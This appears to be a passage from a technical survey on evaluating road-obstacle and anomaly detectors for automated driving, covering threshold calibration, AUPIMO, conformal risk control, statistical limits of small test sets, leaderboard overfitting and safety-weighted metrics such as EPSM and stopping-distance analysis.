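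All three models met this target on new Cityscapes images, where they could keep at least 98% of the pixels. Two also met it on validation images from KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe. None met it on images from the United States or Israel, or on A2D2, an Audi dataset also from Germany. On the American images, the best model could keep only 0.6% of the pixels while staying within the 15% limit.

Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for every image, between the lowest and highest score in that image, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain these results. A car could not do this while driving. In some cases the error rose as the threshold became stricter, because the method rejected correct pixels first. The labels may explain part of the failure, since A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. The study concerns errors on known classes, but an obstacle detector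 faces the same limit.

### AUPRO and AUPIMO in industrial inspection

Factory inspection has the same problem as driving, because nobody can list all possible defects in advance. Its usual metrics are AUROC and the area under the per-region overlap curve (AUPRO). To compute AUPRO, researchers measure the share of each defect that the detector flags and average these shares, so every defect counts equally. They plot this average against the pixel-level false positive rate and take the area under the curve up to a rate of 30%. Dividing by 0.3 scales the result to between 0 and 1.

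A limit of 30% is very lenient. *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) shows a detector of damaged pills with an AUROC of 0.987 and an AUPRO of 0.967. Its score map for one intact pill still contains higher scores than its map for a damaged one.

Their replacement, the area under the per-image overlap curve (AUPIMO), uses normal images to set the thresholds and anomalous images only to measure recall:

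1. For each threshold, compute the average share of pixels that the detector flags in images without any defect.
2. Keep the thresholds at which this share lies between 0.001% and 0.01%.
3. For each image with a defect, average recall over these thresholds on a logarithmic scale.

If recall in one image rises steadily on that scale from 20% at the strict end to 60% at the lenient end, the image's AUPIMO is 0.40. Each image gets its own score, so failures on individual images remain visible. The two best detectors of faulty zippers differ by only 0.1 percentage points in AUROC and 0.4 in AUPRO. AUPIMO separates them more clearly, and several of the compared detectors score 0 on at least one zipper and 1 on another. None of the eight detectors did well on all 27 datasets.

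The argument for setting thresholds with only normal images is that these are the only images developers can sample properly. If known defects help set the thresholds, the result depends on which defects the dataset's makers happened to include. Metrics that average over all recall levels, such as average precision, are also affected, because they include very strict thresholds that find only the easiest defects, and the hardest defect determines their lowest threshold.

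### AUPIMO on the road

Bertoldo and colleagues say AUPIMO could easily be extended to laser scans and video. Driving has an advantage over some factory settings because ordinary roads supply as much normal data as needed. For example, DriveOSS includes ten validation sequences without benchmark anomalies, recorded on different routes from those with anomalies. The 2,384 scans in these ten sequences could be used to set the range of thresholds.

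But the default range would need to change for roads. In a camera image with two million pixels, 0.001% to 0.01% is 20 to 200 pixels. Almost no defects in MVTec AD are that small, so a user can ignore false alarms of this size. On a road, a patch of 200 pixels may be a distant obstacle. The limit is also an average over all normal images, so 200 pixels could mean one false patch of 2,000 pixels in every tenth frame. A road version should therefore set the range by false alarms per hour of ordinary driving instead of by pixels.

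When recall is computed per image, detecting a large pallet can make up for missing a stone only if both are in the same frame, which is a clear improvement over pooled recall. Bertoldo and colleagues prefer computing recall per image rather than per region, partly because small labelling errors create tiny false regions that would count as much as real defects. This reason seems weaker for roads, where annotators can outline and check a few hundred obstacles. Recall per obstacle is also closer to what a car needs.

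Like the airborne challenge, AUPIMO fixes the false alarm rate and measures recall, instead of setting a recall target. This helps because developers can check the false alarm rate before the test but cannot check recall on objects they have never seen. It therefore makes sense to fix the threshold on ordinary roads, measure recall on the test obstacles and reject the detector if recall is too low. If developers then lowered the threshold until recall on the same obstacles was high enough, they would again be choosing it on the test set.

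### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from labelled examples and gives a mathematical guarantee for the average miss rate on new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a pixel detector, the calibration step works as follows:

1. Collect *n* images with labelled anomalies that played no part in training.
2. For each image and each threshold, compute the share of anomaly pixels that the detector misses.
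3. Average these shares over the images. Call the average *R*.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than the permitted miss rate α.

With 99 images and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the missed shares may add up to at most 4, so *R* must be at most 4.04%. The correction allows for a new image in which the detector misses every anomaly pixel. That image would bring the total to at most 5, an average of at most 5% over all 100 images. If each of the 100 images is equally likely to be the new one, the new image's expected missed share is at most 5%.

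The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works or how its scores are distributed, but it does require that the miss rate never rise as the threshold falls. Pixel recall meets this condition. IoU and F1 do not, because a lower threshold also adds false positives. Without the condition, the error can exceed the permitted level by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) adapts the method to such metrics and tests it on the IoU of tumour outlines, so a similar calibration may be possible for region metrics on roads.

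The guarantee holds on average over many draws of calibration and test images, not for each draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the miss rate exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. A developer who calibrates only once may need a stricter method that keeps the miss rate below the limit with, say, 90% probability.

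Like FPR95, an average miss rate over pixels doesn't show whether the detector misses the rims of obstacles or whole obstacles. If the error for an image is instead 1 when the detector completely misses at least one obstacle and 0 otherwise, the same calculation limits the probability of overlooking an obstacle. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a whole recorded run as one example. It bases the threshold on the hardest moment in each run so that, with a chosen probability, the monitor detects every relevant moment in a new run. On a road, one run could be the approach to one obstacle.

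### What the guarantee costs in false alarms

The calibration limits misses but not false alarms. The closest application to road obstacles so far is for known classes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated YOLOv8 to miss, on average, at most 20% of the vehicles and people in an image. In the DAWN photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, separate thresholds for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on the BDD100K driving dataset, meeting the same target resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

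Some targets cannot be met at any threshold. YOLOv8 missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at the lowest score that Taylor and colleagues used, so no threshold could bring the miss rate down to 5%. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) reports the same problem with railway signals, where two of three detectors predicted too few boxes to meet a 10% target. A pixel detector can always meet the target by flagging every pixel. A threshold calibrated for 95% pixel recall might make LR do this on Lost and Found, in which case the guarantee would hold but be useless.

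*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes the calibration step in the training of a polyp detector, which lowers the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average at the same permitted miss rates. The same kind of calibration can limit false positives instead of misses. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) shrink each predicted region by raising the threshold or trimming its edges. This would be risky for road obstacles, since trimming could erase the smallest ones.

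### Why new objects have to resemble the calibration objects

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when all the images are drawn at random from one collection, but generally not when the new image comes from a different city, season or camera than the calibration images.

Taylor and colleagues measured miss rates when the assumption fails. With a threshold calibrated on clear days for a 20% miss rate, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. In DAWN, with a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Using a separate threshold for each condition solved both problems, but the car must then identify the current condition. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera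 alone.

Unknown objects are a harder case than weather, because nobody can collect a calibration set for every kind of unknown object. Suppose a detector has a permitted miss rate of 5%, and 10% of the objects in later use are unlike anything in the calibration set. In the worst case, the detector misses all of these, and its overall miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Extensions of the method add a penalty for the difference between the calibration data and new data, but calculating the penalty requires knowing the size of that difference.

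A conformal guarantee for road obstacles therefore holds only for obstacles like those in the calibration set. It is still useful for common debris such as tyres, pallets and boxes. Developers can estimate how much recall drops on other obstacles by leaving whole types of object out of the calibration set. For example, they could calibrate the threshold on tyres and pallets, measure recall on animals and furniture, then repeat with other combinations. The lowest recall among these tests would better indicate performance on a new kind of obstacle than the 95% recall fixed by FPR95.

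## How much a test set can show about rare misses

Recall on test obstacles is only an estimate of recall on other obstacles. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how many independent chances the detector had to fail, and a test set has far fewer of these than scored pixels.

### Pixels, frames and scenes fail together

When a detector mistakes a grey box for road, it misses nearly all of the box's pixels at once, so 5,000 pixels from one box are hardly more evidence than one. The same applies to laser points. The STU validation scans contain 87,499 anomalous points, but they come from 19 sequences, and Nekrasov and colleagues recorded no more than nine anomalies in any sequence. The points therefore belong to at most 171 objects.

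Suppose a detector finds 95% of these points. The margin of error (for 95% confidence) depends on what counts as one trial:

| One trial | Number of trials | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A point | 87,499 | ±0.14 |
| An object | 171 at most | ±3.3 or more |
| A sequence | 19 | about ±10 |

The margin for objects applies if the detector finds either all of an object or none of it, and the margin for sequences applies if it succeeds or fails on whole sequences. Real detectors fall between these two cases. The supplement to *Spotting the Unexpected* (2025) reports that one detector did better on sequences with larger objects, so results within a sequence tend to be similar.

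Video frames add even less evidence than their number suggests. Chan and colleagues show a sequence from Lost and Found that contributes 18 frames to the test set, several of them almost identical. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials such data are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The 18 frames give only as much information as 1.1 independent frames if their correlation is 0.9, and 1.9 if it is 0.5. RoadObstacle21 has at most six frames from any sequence, and Chan and colleagues chose them so that the distance to the obstacle varies noticeably.

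### The limit after a perfect result

Suppose a detector finds all *n* objects in a test, and the objects are independent. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

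*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the 388 components of RoadObstacle21, the limit is 3/388, or about 0.8%. A detector that misses one obstacle in 130 would still have a 5% chance of detecting all 388. If it misses one in 200, the chance is 14%.

To support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 independent objects if the detector misses none, and about 4,700 if it misses one. A detector must be much better than the requirement to pass the 3,000-object test reliably. With a true miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, it would still miss at least one object about a quarter of the time.

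No published detector is close to a perfect result on RoadObstacle21. The version of SynOE-OD with published counts missed 83 of the 557 separately outlined obstacles. A few hundred objects are enough to show that a detector with that miss rate misses too much, but too few to show that a much better detector misses almost nothing.

### Thirty-one kinds of object in eight scenes

The 388 components are not independent either. They show 31 kinds of object in eight scenes, and a detector may fail on every sleigh or throughout one wet street. The next table gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect result, counting the components, the kinds of object or the scenes as independent trials. For small *n*, it uses the exact equation instead of 3/*n*. The counts are from Chan and colleagues, who group the objects in Lost and Found more coarsely than its makers did.

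| One trial | RoadObstacle21 | Upper limit | Lost and Found without known classes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component | 388 | 0.8% | 1,709 | 0.2% |
| A kind of object | 31 | 9% | 7 | 35% |
| A scene | 8 | 31% | 12 | 22% |

A detector could get a perfect result on RoadObstacle21 and still fail on 9% of all kinds of object, even if the 31 kinds in the dataset were a random sample. Lost and Found has more than four times as many components but gives weaker evidence about new kinds of object.

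Treating a whole scene as one trial is too pessimistic, since a detector can find one obstacle in a scene and miss another. But even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each scene reduces the effective number of components from 388 to about 67, which raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.8% to roughly 4%.

Results on RoadObstacle21 differ greatly between scenes. Chan and colleagues divide the 327 images into seven groups by road surface and surroundings. The table gives the mean region F1 of two detectors from the 2021 comparison.

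| Road | Images | Maximized entropy | Road inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 0.425 | 0.184 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 0.719 | 0.472 |
| Gravel | 33 | 0.887 | 0.747 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 0.702 | 0.798 |
| Motorway | 30 | 0.351 | 0.781 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 0.306 | 0.220 |
| Bricks | 39 | 0.610 | 0.737 |

Over all images, maximized entropy scores well above the other detector, 0.542 against 0.402, but the two are almost equal when averaged over the seven groups, at 0.571 and 0.563. The 95% interval for the difference between these averages runs from −0.22 to 0.23, so seven groups are too few to tell which detector would do better on a new kind of road. The benchmark's default rule probably chose the threshold separately for each group, which may explain part of the change from the pooled result.

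All these limits also assume that the test objects are a random sample of what a car will meet. Chan and colleagues chose and placed their obstacles, and they describe the objects and streets as highly biased towards Europe. In STU, only two of the 70 sequences with anomalies show objects that the researchers came across in traffic. No formula corrects for kinds of objects that are missing from a test set because nobody thought to include them.

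### Telling 95% from 97%

Suppose detector A finds 369 of the 388 components (95%) and detector B finds 376 (97%). If the components are independent, the 95% interval for recall is 92.5% to 96.8% for A and 94.7% to 98.2% for B. Because both detectors were tested on the same obstacles, the overlap between these intervals is not enough to tell whether the detectors differ in recall.

A paired comparison ignores the components that both detectors find or both miss. It counts only those that one finds and the other misses. If the detectors are equally good, each of these components is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour A or B. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. B always has seven more finds than A, but the split can vary:

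| Found only by B | Found only by A | Probability if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 19 | 12 | 28% |

At the usual 5% significance level, B counts as better than A only if A finds at most one component that B misses. Checking this requires a list of the components each detector found, because the two recall figures don't show which ones they were. A benchmark server could publish that list without releasing the outlines.

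The overlap between the two detectors' misses also determines how large a test should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 95% and 97% recall, researchers need about 390 independent components if B finds everything that A finds, and about 1,500 if the two detectors' misses are unrelated. If A's seven extra misses are all on one snowy street, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, even if B finds everything that A finds.

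### Resampling whole sequences

Metrics such as average precision have no simple formula for the margin of error, but researchers can estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with repetition allowed, and recompute the metric. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The draws must use whole groups of correlated pixels, because drawing single pixels would treat them as independent.

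Zhang and colleagues measure how much camera images help ReinSeg on the 19 STU validation sequences. They compute average precision for each sequence with and without the images, then resample the 19 differences so that a long sequence cannot dominate. The images raise average precision by a mean of 3.07 percentage points, with an interval from 1.81 to 4.48, and 16 of the 19 sequences improve. When all points are pooled, the gain is 5.65 percentage points, well above the interval. The pooled gain is a different measure that gives more weight to sequences with many anomalous points.

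This is good evidence that the images help in these surroundings, but the paper gives an interval only for average precision, not for FPR95. ReinSeg's FPR95 of 10.61% is about one percentage point lower than that of REL, a method trained with artificial outliers. Changing ReinSeg's image network or the number of cameras shifts its FPR95 by as much. For example, a smaller image network gives 9.23%. The published numbers also don't allow a sequence-by-sequence comparison with REL, because Zhang and colleagues took REL's results from the REL paper.

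Other fields have the same problem with grouped data. *Knowledge-Guided Local-to-Global Anomaly Learning for Longitudinal Medication Trajectories* (2026) resamples whole accounts because several test cases can come from one account. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts in Vision-Language Medical Image* (2026) groups 681 colonoscopy frames into 273 video sequences and resamples the sequences as a check.

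Scores also vary with training, because the same network trained from different random starting values gives different results. An interval from resampling test data does not include this variation, as *Learning Temporal Evidence Selection for Video Anomaly Understanding* (2026) notes about its own intervals. *TraXion* (2026), which looks for rare anomalies in records of events, reports five training runs, each with a resampling interval. One run has an average precision of 0.0118, with an interval from 0.0088 to 0.0173. A rival method's 0.0112 lies inside the intervals of three of the five runs, so the paper claims only that the two methods are in the same range.

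The bootstrap fails when a detector misses nothing in the test set. Every resample also contains no misses, so the interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 0%. The 3/*n* bound gives a sensible answer in this case.

### Leaderboards and repeated submissions

Leaderboards rarely give any interval. Chan and colleagues report only single values for each detector, as does the OoDIS leaderboard of Nekrasov and colleagues. In December 2024, the three OoDIS entries for object boxes scored 36.22, 11.14 and 1.24, and with gaps that large an interval is probably unnecessary. But the average precision of the best detectors on RoadObstacle21 differs by only about 0.01. The open-world leaderboard of JRDB, a robot vision benchmark, gives results per sequence for each submission, so submissions could at least be compared sequence by sequence.

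Repeated submissions make small gaps even less reliable. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 95%, and their misses are unrelated. On 388 independent components, each version misses about 19 on average, but the best-scoring version will typically miss only about 12. The team can report 97% recall without improving the detector. Versions of one detector usually miss many of the same obstacles, so the real effect would be smaller.

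SegmentMeIfYouCan keeps its test labels private, which prevents developers from training on them. But the test images are public, so a team could label them by hand, and it could also learn something about the private labels from every score it gets back. Developers also have little else to tune on. The public validation set for the obstacle track has 30 images with 45 obstacles, and Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on it because it is not representative. Road inpainting has a higher average precision than SynBoost on the validation set (0.904 against 0.814) but a lower one on the hidden test set (0.526 against 0.703).

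Some benchmarks limit the number of submissions. WildDash, a test of driving-scene recognition, accepts three in total, which participants must not use to adjust parameters. The NeurIPS 2022 CellSeg challenge, a contest in outlining cells, allows one successful submission on the test set, according to its *Evaluation Metrics* page. Such limits restrain a single team, but the whole field can still gradually adapt to the same images as each paper builds on methods that scored well. New test data prevent this, and *Fishyscapes* (2019) announced a new set every three months for that purpose.

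### What certification would take

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They cite its limited range of anomalies and the risk that researchers will design methods that overfit to it, even though its labels are private. They add in the documentation that certification would require "at least a larger dataset".

Another thousand images from the same eight scenes would add little. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the 3,000 objects would have to be nearly independent, with new objects in new places. Labelling each STU scene took an annotator about six hours, so 3,000 scenes would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Marking only the obstacle in a few frames would be much faster and would be enough to count missed objects.

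## Weighing errors by the danger they cause

The metrics described so far count all misses equally, even in a test with thousands of independent objects. They ignore how far away an obstacle is, how fast the car is approaching it, how tall it is and whether it lies in the car's path, so a missed brick on the far side of the road counts as much as one in front of the wheels.

### When a detection comes too late

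If the software needs *t* seconds to react and the car then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops within

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a half-second delay covers 14 metres before it starts to brake. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 55 metres to stop, for a total of 69 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total is 110 metres. The next table gives the speed at which the car hits the obstacle if it brakes at the first detection.

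| First detection | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | stops | stops |
| 90 m | stops | 46 km/h |
| 60 m | 40 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 50 m | 59 km/h | 79 km/h |

Suppose a test vehicle rolls slowly towards a pallet and records 100 frames, the first ten from between 90 and 60 metres away and the rest from closer. Detector A misses the pallet only in the first ten frames. Detector B finds it in the first frame but misses it in 30 later ones. Per-frame recall is 90% for A and 70% for B. However, on a dry road at 100 km/h, a car with detector A would hit the pallet at 40 km/h, while a car with detector B would stop 21 metres short of it.

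Perfect recall within the 50-metre limit of the STU benchmark would not prevent every collision. A car travelling at 100 km/h that first detects an obstacle 50 metres away hits it at 59 km/h, even on a dry road.

### Detection rate by distance

The simplest remedy is to group the obstacles into distance bands of, say, 10 metres and report the share detected in each. Anyone who knows the car's speed can then look up the band that matters. At 50 km/h the stopping distance on a dry road is 21 metres, so a detector that works reliably up to 60 metres may be good enough for a city but have too short a range for a motorway.

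The rate within one band is still a rate over frames. For braking, a better metric scores whole encounters, as in the airborne challenge, and reports the share of obstacles that the detector first finds while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance.

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a stricter version for pedestrians, the greatest distance within which a detector misses nobody. This metric is easy to understand, but a single badly lit pedestrian can determine the result. Adding pedestrians to the test can lower this distance but never raise it, so results from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

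### A distant pallet and a nearby leaf

Pixel size is a poor measure of danger because it depends on both an object's real size and its distance. In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2023) calculate how many pixels wide a one-metre-wide object would appear at each point of the road. This width is *f*/*z* for a camera with focal length *f*, measured in pixels, and an object at distance *z*.

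Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is mounted 1.5 metres above the road. A EUR-pallet 1.2 metres wide and 14 cm high, 100 metres away, covers about 24 by 3 pixels, or about 70 in total. A leaf 10 cm across, lying flat on the road 10 metres away, covers about 20 by 3 pixels, or about 60 in total. A filter that deletes every detection below 50 pixels, like the one in SegmentMeIfYouCan, would keep the leaf but delete the pallet if it were more than about 118 metres away.

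A pallet covers 100 times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 100 metres. Pooled pixel recall therefore gives the most weight to detections made when a fast car can no longer stop, and hardly any to the earlier ones that would prevent the collision.

Lis and colleagues gave their network this map of expected sizes so it could learn to ignore leaves and wet patches near the car. On RoadObstacle21, the map raised mean region F1 from 0.525 to 0.671 and pixel average precision from 0.706 to 0.752. A benchmark could also use such a map to set its minimum object size in centimetres instead of pixels. The calculation assumes a flat road and a known camera angle, so it becomes unreliable on hills and over bumps.

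### Danger zones around a boat

Benchmarks for uncrewed boats already score nearby obstacles separately. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) defines a danger zone as the area the boat can reach within ten seconds at 1.5 m/s, a circle with a radius of 15 metres. The organisers locate this circle in each image using the camera's position and motion sensor readings.

MODS, a benchmark with about 100 video sequences, uses the same radius. According to *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022), it reports F1 for floating obstacles both over all navigable water and within that radius. For fixed obstacles such as the shore, it measures the share of the water's edge that the detector locates correctly.

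A car would need a zone that grows with its speed and follows its lane, since a car cannot drive sideways. A zone marks which obstacles are dangerous now but weights them all equally, so a detection one metre from the boat's bow counts as much as one at the edge of the circle. If the radius equals the stopping distance, the detector has to find an obstacle while the obstacle is still outside the zone.

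### The comprehensive safety metric

Researchers in automated driving have tried to combine distance, speed and severity in a single score. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score from 0 to 1 that they first presented in 2020. It multiplies a measure of detection quality by penalties for danger and delay:

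1. **Quality.** For detection, average the overlap of the matched boxes with an accuracy term, which is 1 minus the number of misses and false alarms per true object. Tracking gets a similar score. Boxes close to the car have to fit more tightly than distant ones.
2. **Collision relevance.** Predict where the car and every object will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. An undetected object is critical if it comes closer than the distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving from 2017. The worst such object in a frame multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if someone would probably die.
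3. **Time.** Measure how long each object stays undetected after it comes within its RSS distance. Up to 0.1 seconds costs nothing. If the weighted average delay reaches the car's braking time, the score is 0. Delays longer than the mean count double.

In one street scene with nine objects, the detector finds five and produces no false alarms, so recall is 56% and precision is 100%. The safety score is 0, because one of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course. Volk and colleagues increased the recorded speeds to create this danger.

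They also compared three object detectors on KITTI, which was recorded on real drives, and on simulated roads. The table shows where the score differs most from recall.

| Scene | Detector | Recall | Precision | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Faster-RCNN | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| KITTI | RRC | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | YOLOv3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Simulated motorway | RRC | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
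| Simulated country road | YOLOv3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Simulated country road | RRC | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The 0.23 gap between the scores of RRC and Faster-RCNN on KITTI has little to do with danger. Faster-RCNN produces more than four times as many false alarms as RRC, which would lower its score by about 0.2 through the accuracy term alone.

The motorway results are better evidence that the metric measures something new. RRC finds the fewest objects there but gets the highest score because, according to Volk and colleagues, it finds the most collision-relevant ones. Tighter boxes may also have raised its score.

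On the country road, RRC's score is 0.79, but the published formula gives at most 0.57 if every object counts. A recall of 0.14 makes the accuracy term 0.14, and averaging that with a perfect overlap of 1 gives 0.57. The calculation must therefore leave out the distant second vehicle, which Volk and colleagues describe as irrelevant to safety. Leaving it out is sensible for braking, but it makes the score depend heavily on which objects the RSS distances exclude.

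### EPSM

A missed object is more dangerous if the car also misjudges its lane. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines errors in object and lane detection. It drops tracking from the object score because tracking depends so strongly on detection that the older metric in effect counted the same errors twice.

Each object gets a criticality between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. Near misses count as well. Severity comes from accident statistics. For a pedestrian aged 40, the model gives a probability of death of about 5% at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h. An object's weight is its criticality multiplied by its severity. The worst error counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts four times as much.

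The lane score depends on how far ahead the detector finds the lane, how far its line is from the true one and whether the error would take the car into oncoming traffic. The two scores are then combined so that the worse one dominates:

combined score = 1 − [((1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

With an object score of 0.2 and a lane score of 0.9, the result is 0.30, whereas a plain average would be 0.55. A final adjustment lowers the score if an undetected object lies in the lane predicted as the car's path.

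Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 accident scenarios, using simulated detectors whose errors they could control. In one scenario, the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle approaches, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, mean recall is 0.950 and the mean object score is 0.697.

In these examples, the formula does what its designers intended. The test did not measure whether a detector with a higher EPSM score leads to fewer accidents, because no car acted on the detections.

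### Covering the side that faces the car

A more direct approach is to judge detections by the information a car needs in order to stop. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. The object's back and class do not matter, because the car should not hit anything.

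The corresponding score is the share of the object's outline in the camera view that the predicted box covers, multiplied by a distance ratio. This ratio is the true distance divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1, then averaged over the nearest point and the two visible outer corners. If a box covers 90% of a truck's outline and places it at 22 metres instead of 20, the score is 0.9 × 20/22, or 0.82. If the box covers the whole outline and places the truck at 18 metres, the score is 1.

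A detector could score well under this rule by putting every box directly in front of the car, which would stop the car from moving at all. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and use the score alongside ordinary accuracy metrics. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) averages the score with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), a standard measure that also reflects misses and false alarms.

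They then checked the metrics against collisions in a closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on its detections and its movements change what it meets next. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each metric and the collision rate, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Safety score, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
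| NDS and safety score combined | 0.925 |

The safety score alone is hardly better than NDS, so the gain comes from the combination. The size of that gain is uncertain because each detector contributes only one point to the correlation. With ten detectors, for example, the 95% interval would be 0.71 to 0.98 for the combined metric and 0.36 to 0.95 for NDS. Even so, this is the only metric discussed here whose designers compared it with collisions.

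Giving more weight to the near side can also change how systems compare. Liao and colleagues evaluated laser detectors at an intersection, with and without additional roadside sensors. The roadside sensors raised ordinary average precision from 57.0% to 67.5%. When the overlap measure gave more weight to the near side, they raised it only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the additional data tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

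A separate experiment used this weighted overlap to train SparseDrive, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. Averaged over ten training runs, the rate at which its planned paths collided with other road users fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its detection score (NDS) also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The images came from recorded drives, so the other vehicles could not react to the new paths.

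### What has to change for unknown objects

All of these safety metrics were designed for detectors of known objects such as cars and pedestrians. Such detectors return a box with a class, a size and often a speed. An anomaly detector returns only a patch of flagged pixels or points, which may not be enough to determine the object's height, its mass or whether it will move.

A benchmark can take into account some physical properties that the detector cannot determine. Whoever places a concrete block or an empty cardboard box on a test road can weigh and measure it. The benchmark can then count missing the block as severe and missing the box as almost harmless, even though the detector cannot tell them apart. Height matters as well as weight, because a car can pass over a flat board but not over a block. For objects found by chance in traffic, annotators would have to estimate weight and height,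 and the cautious choice would be to assume the more dangerous value.

Motion is harder to handle because the accident statistics behind EPSM apply to vehicles and people, not to deer or rolling tyres. For pedestrians, EPSM also uses a circle containing every point they could reach within four seconds. The same circle could be drawn for an unknown animal, but at a running speed of 10 m/s it would have a radius of 40 metres and cover much of the scene. Treating every unknown object this way would make almost all of them critical. It seems more practical to assume that an object is stationary unless the annotators know that it can move.

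The rule about the near side is the easiest to carry over because it doesn't depend on the object's class. But it requires the object's distance, which a single camera can estimate only from the point where the object touches the road. In the camera described above, the base of an object 50 metres away lies 60 pixels below the horizon. If the detector misses the lowest six pixels, about 15 cm of the object, the base appears to be 54 pixels below the horizon, which corresponds to 56 metres. This error makes the car brake later, whereas missing six pixels at the top would be harmless. A laser scanner or a second camera avoids this problem by measuring the distance directly.

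### Two safety metrics that rarely agree

Metrics that measure the same thing should give similar results. Rønnestad and colleagues tested two safety metrics on drives from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore.

Planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how much the car's positions predicted by path-planning software differ when the software is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. A value of 0 means no difference, and higher values are worse.

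The second, the Object Criticality Model, weights each object by its distance, the time to a possible collision and whether its path crosses the car's. It uses these weights to calculate recall and precision. Suppose three objects have weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. A detector that misses only the last has a weighted recall of 93%, and one that misses only the first has 29%, although ordinary recall is 67% for both.

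Over 894 scenes, the correlation between PKL and a weighted F1 was only 0.21. It rose to 0.58 when Rønnestad and colleagues deleted correct detections near the car and kept only scenes with at most four cars. PKL was more sensitive to false detections of cars, while the weighted F1 was more sensitive to missed cars. The next table shows one scene where the car turns right while two others pass in front of it. Each cell gives PKL, then weighted recall.

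| Change to the detections | SSN | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67, 0.998 | 0.68, 0.989 |
| Invented car added | 5.17, 0.998 | 20.74, 0.989 |
| Nearest car deleted | 3.31, 0.720 | 4.50, 0.717 |

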